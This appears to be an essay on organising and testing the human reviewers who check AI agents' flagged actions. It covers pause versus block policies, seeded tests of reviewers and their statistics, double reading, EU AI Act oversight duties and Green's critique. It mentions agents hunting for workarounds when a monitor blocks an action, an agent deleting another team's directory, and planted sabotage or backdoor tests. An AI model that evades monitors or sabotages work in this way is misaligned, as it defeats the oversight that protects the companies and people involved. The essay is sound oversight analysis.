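With an automatic pause, those ten flags would delay work by five hours if each took the reviewer 30 minutes, and by 20 hours if the queue was busy and each took two hours. Pausing can therefore hold up work far more than human approval does, even though it requires only a seventh as many human decisions. It suits rare, severe alerts at a company with someone on call to answer them.

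The value of a pause also depends on how often the flags are right. A pause is worthwhile if:

chance that the flag is right × harm the pause would prevent > cost of the pause

If 0.89% of flags are right, as in the earlier example of an unfiltered monitor, a pause is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by a correct flag is more than about 110 times the harm done by the pause. Pausing one agent for half an hour meets that condition when the danger is a leak of customer data, but not when it is the loss of some temporary files.

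Reversibility is the best guide to when to review an action. Reviewing it afterwards is enough when people can easily undo it and the company will review it before it is too late to do so. Most edits to code in a project folder are like this, and so is deleting files that have a backup. Holding up every such action would take more time than making the occasional repair.

An automatic block suits irreversible actions that software can recognise, such as sending private data to an unknown address. If the block is wrong, the agent only has to try again. But Pistillo and colleagues note that blocking monitors generally stop single actions, which leaves an agent free to look for workarounds at machine speed. Anthropic's classifier for test environments avoids this by also ending the task.

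A pause is the better choice when the agent's general behaviour is suspicious and nobody can predict which action will do the damage. The alert of 27 June, for example, was good reason to stop the run until somebody understood it, even though it didn't identify one command that software could have blocked. Pausing is less suitable when stopping halfway is itself harmful, such as when an agent is moving a live database between machines.

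Human approval makes sense for rare, irreversible actions that depend on something only a person knows. For example, the developer may know that a production table is obsolete when no file records it. But approval only works if the person is paying attention, and the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Waiting for people also slows the work. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Much of that time is probably spent waiting for the next instruction rather than for an approval, but the figure shows how quickly people become the slowest part of the process.

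Pistillo and colleagues expect that long review times will lead companies to let AI agents intervene directly, for example by ending a job or removing another agent's access. Letting software stop an agent is easier to justify than letting it approve a dangerous action, because a person can usually restart a job that software stopped by mistake.

Often the easiest solution is to change the action itself so that it can be undone. The software on the shared server could move deleted files to a holding folder and empty that folder after 30 days. The agent would carry on without interruption, and a reviewer who opened the case a week later could restore `runs_0417` with one command. But the files would still take up space for those 30 days, and the developer had asked for 200 GB that afternoon.

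## Testing reviewers and organising their work

A 30-day holding folder saves `runs_0417` only if the reviewer recognises that the agent shouldn't have deleted it. To measure how often reviewers recognise harm, a company can run a seeded test, in which it places known harmful cases among the reviewers' real ones and counts how many they catch.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, has planted failures in real agent trajectories to see which ones two monitors, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review, would miss. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, wrote in November 2026 that nobody had run or published a comparable test of the people who review what monitors flag. They added that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Apollo has an interest in more testing, but Anthropic has acknowledged that it hadn't extensively evaluated its human review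 step, which supports the claim. No such test appears to have been published since, although a company may have tested its reviewers privately.

The closest experiment tested users of agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that produced no error. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Asking reviewers how sure they are therefore can't replace testing them.

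### Running a seeded test

A coordinator from outside the review team first needs realistic harmful cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests synthetic failures, known bad outputs, and replays of near misses. For the server case, the coordinator could take a real run in which an agent correctly deleted its own project's results, then change the owner's name in the directory listing to someone from another team. The rest of the record stays authentic, including its length and irrelevant tool output.

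The coordinator knows the right answer to a constructed test case. For a case from the company's history, experts first have to establish the answer, taking as much time as they need. The company can then see what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

The test also needs harmless cases that look suspicious, such as the same deletion with a message from `mkovacs` allowing it. Without them, a reviewer who called everything harmful would get a perfect score.

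The coordinator adds each test case to the queue without telling the reviewers, and gives it a plausible date and the usual flag and summary from the monitor. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when it runs them or which cases are tests.

The review software then logs the verdict, the time it took and which parts of the record the reviewer opened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often people approve something without opening the available evidence. Reviewers should also write down their reasons, because a verdict can be right by accident. For example, a reviewer might call the run harmful because of an odd but innocent command, without noticing the deletion.

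Once the reviewer has decided, the coordinator removes the test case. If the verdict is "harmful", the coordinator has to reveal the test before anyone stops a real agent or alarms `mkovacs`. The coordinator must also remove a case that the reviewer cleared from the company's incident statistics and from any data the company uses to adjust its monitors. Reviewers should treat every case as real until the coordinator tells them otherwise. If they don't, they may delay their response to a real emergency because they expect to hear that it was a drill.

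Finally, the coordinator calculates a miss rate from the harmful cases and a false alarm rate from the harmless ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes also measuring the quality of the intervention, the reviewer's mental load and how well the recovery went. A test that ends at the reviewer's verdict can't assess intervention or recovery, so the company also needs occasional drills in a closed environment, where the reviewer has to find the stop button and use it.

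### How many cases a test needs

If reviewers miss a share m of harmful cases, their chance of catching all of n independent seeded cases is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

A team that misses 5% of seeded cases has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60. If reviewers catch all 60, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below about 5%. At five seeded cases a week, the test takes 12 weeks.

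| Harmful cases seeded | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Time at five a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% | 4 weeks |
| 60 | 0 | 5% | 12 weeks |
| 60 | 1 | 8% | 12 weeks |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 60 weeks |

Even a team that misses 2% of harmful cases has only about a 30% chance of catching all 60. If it misses one, the company would need 93 cases in total to get the limit back below 5%.

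A company can detect bad reviewing much sooner. A team that misses half of all harmful cases has only a 3% chance of catching all of the first five, so the company would probably notice a problem within a week.

These limits apply to the team as a whole. If five reviewers share the 60 cases equally, each gets 12, and a perfect score on 12 shows only that a person's miss rate is below about 22%. That is too imprecise to judge individuals, and punishing them for single misses would encourage them to try to spot the tests.

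The cases must also vary. Sixty versions of the server deletion would test whether reviewers check who owns a directory, but not whether they notice leaked passwords.

### Testing reviewers with and without the monitor

If the coordinator puts test cases directly into the review queue, the test measures only the reviewers. Putting the cases into ordinary agent traffic also tests the monitor and the filter, because a case reaches a reviewer only if the monitor flags it and the filter keeps it.

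Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people. Read literally, this miss rate counts a flaw as caught even if the reviewer dismissed the monitor's flag. The measure would be more useful if it counted a flaw as caught only when a person judged it harmful or software blocked it.

A company can measure the miss rates of the whole chain and of the reviewers in one test by recording where each planted case stops. With the invented success rates from the start (90% for the monitor, 80% for the filter and 70% for the reviewer), 43 of 60 planted cases would reach a reviewer, who would recognise 30 of them. The whole chain would miss 50% of the planted cases. The reviewers would miss 30% of the cases they saw, though that figure would be based on only 43 cases.

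Multiplying the monitor's and the reviewers' separate test results can give the wrong catch rate for the two together, because reviewers' success depends on which cases reach them. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, also points out this dependence. Suppose that half of all harmful cases are obvious and half are subtle. The monitor and the reviewers, tested separately, each catch 90% of the obvious cases and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. Multiplying 60% by 60% predicts that together they catch 36%. But three-quarters of the harmful cases that reach reviewers are obvious, so reviewers recognise 75% of the harmful cases they see, and the two together catch 45%. Changing the monitor's threshold changes this mix, so the company should then test the reviewers again.

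*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes testing the whole oversight chain in a copy of a company's working environment. An AI system would be told to sabotage experiments, manipulate evaluation results or insert backdoors (hidden ways into a system). The company would report the share of these actions that its oversight detects, overall and for each type of task. The paper rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate because the copy has to mirror real work closely. It also notes that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure how well a company's day-to-day oversight works.

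Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar test for major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as approving a large training run. The company would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and report how many the decision-makers override. It would need to plant sound proposals too, because a manager who rejected everything would score 100%.

### Airports and laboratories

US regulators already require seeded tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs security at US airports, projects images of weapons onto live X-ray images of bags and measures how often screeners spot them, as Pistillo and colleagues describe. Many airports around the world use this technique, called threat image projection. Screeners learn at once whether they spotted or missed a projected weapon. They would otherwise get little feedback, because real weapons are rare.

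Published results tend to cover changes in screeners' performance, with little on how well screeners perform at particular airports. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes one study that used projected threats at checkpoints. When the workload was high, the share of prohibited items that screeners detected dropped by 2% after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on. An AI company could use seeded cases in the same way to find out when its reviewers start missing more of them.

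Organisations also need to use the test results they collect. In a 2016 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, urged the Transportation Security Administration to ensure its testing data were complete and to use them fully in training and operations.

Clinical laboratories in the United States have to analyse samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. This resembles a seeded test, except that the laboratory usually knows which samples are tests. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent disguised test samples to 13 laboratories through the drug treatment clinics that the laboratories served. The laboratories' error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with known test samples than with routine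 ones.

Safety reviewers might act differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that seeded tests plausibly overstate detection in real work for this reason. A company can limit the effect by never announcing a test period and by spreading the planted cases thinly. It can also ask reviewers afterwards which cases they thought were planted. If they guess no better than chance, suspicion probably didn't affect the result much.

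### Unrealistic cases and unusual prevalence

Planted cases can differ visibly from real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes fictitious weapons that appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or that float at an angle above neatly packed luggage. A planted agent run might contain a username that doesn't exist or a command dated before the project began. Reviewers who learn these signs will recognise the planted cases without getting better at detecting real harmful actions.

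The planted harmless cases help to expose this problem. If the coordinator builds them with the same tools as the planted harmful ones, they will contain the same signs, and reviewers who rely on those signs will call them harmful too. A sudden rise in false alarms on planted cases but not on real ones would suggest that reviewers are recognising the coordinator's work.

Seeding also makes harmful cases more common in the queue. Five seeded cases among 50 real ones make up 9% of the queue, and the real rate of harmful cases may be far lower. People miss rare targets more often, so reviewers may do better during the test than they would without it. Spreading the seeded cases more thinly reduces this effect but lengthens the test, and 60 cases at one a week take more than a year.

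Airports use the same effect to their advantage by projecting fictitious threats, partly to keep screeners used to finding something. An AI company could likewise make seeding permanent, and the miss rate it measured would then apply to its reviewers' normal working conditions. A good result would no longer apply if the company stopped seeding. The company should still watch false alarms, which rose sharply in the breast-screening simulation with fake targets.

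### A second reader

A company could have two people read each case independently, and act if either finds harm. If each misses 30% of harmful cases and their errors are unrelated, only 9% will be missed by both (0.3 × 0.3).

In practice, the second reader helps less, because some cases are difficult for everyone. Suppose that reviewers miss 10% of the easier half of cases and 50% of the harder half. Each still misses 30% on average, but together they miss 13%:

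½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.5² = 0.13

The readers haven't influenced each other at all. They do worse than the simple calculation predicts only because they tend to struggle with the same cases. For two equally skilled readers who work independently:

share both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases

The variance here is 0.04, which accounts for the difference between 9% and 13%. In the extreme case, where all readers catch the same 70% of cases and miss the rest, a second reader catches no additional cases.

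In the server case, two reviewers would have this problem if they both read the same summary and it left out the owner of `runs_0417`. A second reviewer is more useful if they see different evidence or have different knowledge. For example, one reviewer could start from the summary and the other from a list of deletions, or the company could pair a security specialist with a colleague of the developer.

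Taylor and Potts (2008) reviewed studies of double reading in breast screening, in which two people read each mammogram and a further step settled their disagreements. Compared with a single reader, double reading raised cancer detection by an estimated 2% to 15% and reduced the number of women recalled for more tests by 4% to 8%. If single readers missed 20% of cancers and their errors were unrelated, acting whenever either reader saw a cancer would have raised detection from 80% to 96%, a gain of 20%. The measured gain was smaller, probably in part because readers missed some of the same cancers, though settling disagreements also discards some correct alarms.

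The rule for combining two verdicts matters as much as the number of readers. Suppose that each reader recognises 70% of harmful cases, wrongly condemns 5% of harmless ones and makes errors unrelated to the other's:

| Rule | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases condemned |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 5% |
| Act if either says "harmful" | 91% | 9.75% |
| Act only if both say "harmful" | 49% | 0.25% |

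It makes sense to pause a run if either reviewer calls for it, since the company can restart it. The company should want both reviewers to agree before it accuses an employee of misusing an agent.

### Specialists, shifts and the authority to stop

Some indirect evidence supports sending cases to specialists. In the code review experiments, people tended to find flaws they had learned to look for through their own work, but nobody has measured this effect for agent trajectories. A company could test it by giving the same seeded database cases to a database engineer and a general reviewer.

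Specialisation can also lengthen the wait, because a database expert's queue can grow while a network expert has nothing to do. Take two reviewers who each clear 10 cases an hour. If 9.5 cases arrive an hour in total, splitting them into two equal queues raises the mean time from arrival to decision from about 8 minutes to 11, which is a small delay to accept for better judgement. If 19 arrive, the split raises it from about one hour to two. A busy team should therefore keep specialists for cases that need them.

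Evidence on shift length comes mainly from airports. The European Union allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. The limit wouldn't transfer directly to reviewing agent actions, because a screener judges a bag in seconds, while a reviewer may need hours for one trajectory.

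A company could look for fatigue by comparing the share of seeded cases that reviewers catch in the first and second halves of a shift. With 30 cases in each half, it would probably notice a fall from 90% to 60%, but it couldn't tell a fall to 80% from chance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends also tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule or escalate. When the load gets too high, the company can add reviewers or pause low-priority agents. Pausing agents is quicker than training new reviewers and immediately reduces the number of new flags.

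A correct verdict prevents further harm only if somebody acts on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back actions. Without that authority, a reviewer has to persuade the team that owns the run to act, and that team has a deadline and a reason to believe nothing is wrong. This may explain part of the 2.5 hours between the start of review and the end of the run in OpenAI's September 2026 incident.

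Reviewers with direct authority will sometimes stop useful work by mistake. A company that criticises them for every mistake will teach them to wait for more evidence, so it should judge a stop by what the reviewer knew at the time. It can limit the disruption by letting any reviewer pause a run but requiring a second person to cancel it.

The path from a reviewer's verdict to action needs its own test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises companies to name the person who makes the final decision and to send a real rejection through the whole process. This could reveal that the named person has left the company or that the reviewer's account can't stop jobs on the cluster. Naming people isn't enough to keep their skills up to date, so the test also serves as practice.

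### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some AI systems to allow effective human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the published text of that part of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
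- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (the law uses the term "automation bias")
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Under a separate duty, deployers (the organisations that use the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*.

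When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This "both must agree" rule protects people from being wrongly identified but doesn't catch matches that the system missed.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but according to Leaseurope, which represents Europe's leasing industry, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It did not change the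 wording of Article 14.

Article 14 also applies only to high-risk systems, which include those used in critical areas of education, hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, but one that frees disk space on a company's own server probably wouldn't. Most internal review of agents at AI companies therefore seems to fall outside Article 14.

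Even where it applies, the article doesn't set a maximum miss rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could check compliance. A checklist would ask whether somebody has told the overseers about automation bias and whether a stop button exists. An empirical test would have the overseers supervise the system for a set period and measure whether they notice and correct its errors. The checklist takes little work, but an organisation could complete it without its overseers catching anything. Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard, given evidence that instructions don't reliably prevent it.

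### Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these rest on an untested assumption. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. The first is that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The second is that, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility for the harm to the person who was supposed to prevent it.

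Green wrote about government algorithms, but the argument applies easily to agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticises governance frameworks for assuming oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice. A company might give an agent more dangerous permissions because a person reviews its flagged actions. If that person catches very little, the company would have been safer with no reviewer and fewer permissions.

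The strongest reply to Green is that people's ability to oversee a system depends heavily on conditions that a company can change and test. In one of the code review experiments, for example, reviewers were far more likely to find security faults when they were told to look for them. Green's evidence may therefore show only that people fail under the usual conditions, not that they must fail. A rule could require an organisation to prove that its reviewers catch enough harmful cases in their normal work before it relies on them.

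Green would accept much of this. He proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human oversight, then submit both claims to public review. He disagrees with defenders of oversight rules mainly about who has to provide the proof, and when. It seems right to require it from the organisation before deployment, because the organisation controls the reviewers' workload, training and tools.

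Langer and colleagues warn that empirical testing is expensive and requires expertise in human behaviour, and that its results may not transfer from one setting to another. An organisation might also have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff change. These problems are serious for a small business that uses one hiring tool, but much less so for an AI company that already has a review queue. Five seeded cases a week, at ten minutes each, would take its reviewers 50 minutes, and if each case took a day to build, one full-time coordinator could supply them.

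A test alone doesn't answer Green's second point, since a company could publish a poor score and change nothing. The company would have to decide in advance what happens if reviewers fail. For example, agents could lose permission to delete shared files until the miss rate falls below a set limit. A company unwilling to accept such a consequence shouldn't cite human review as a reason for giving agents that permission.
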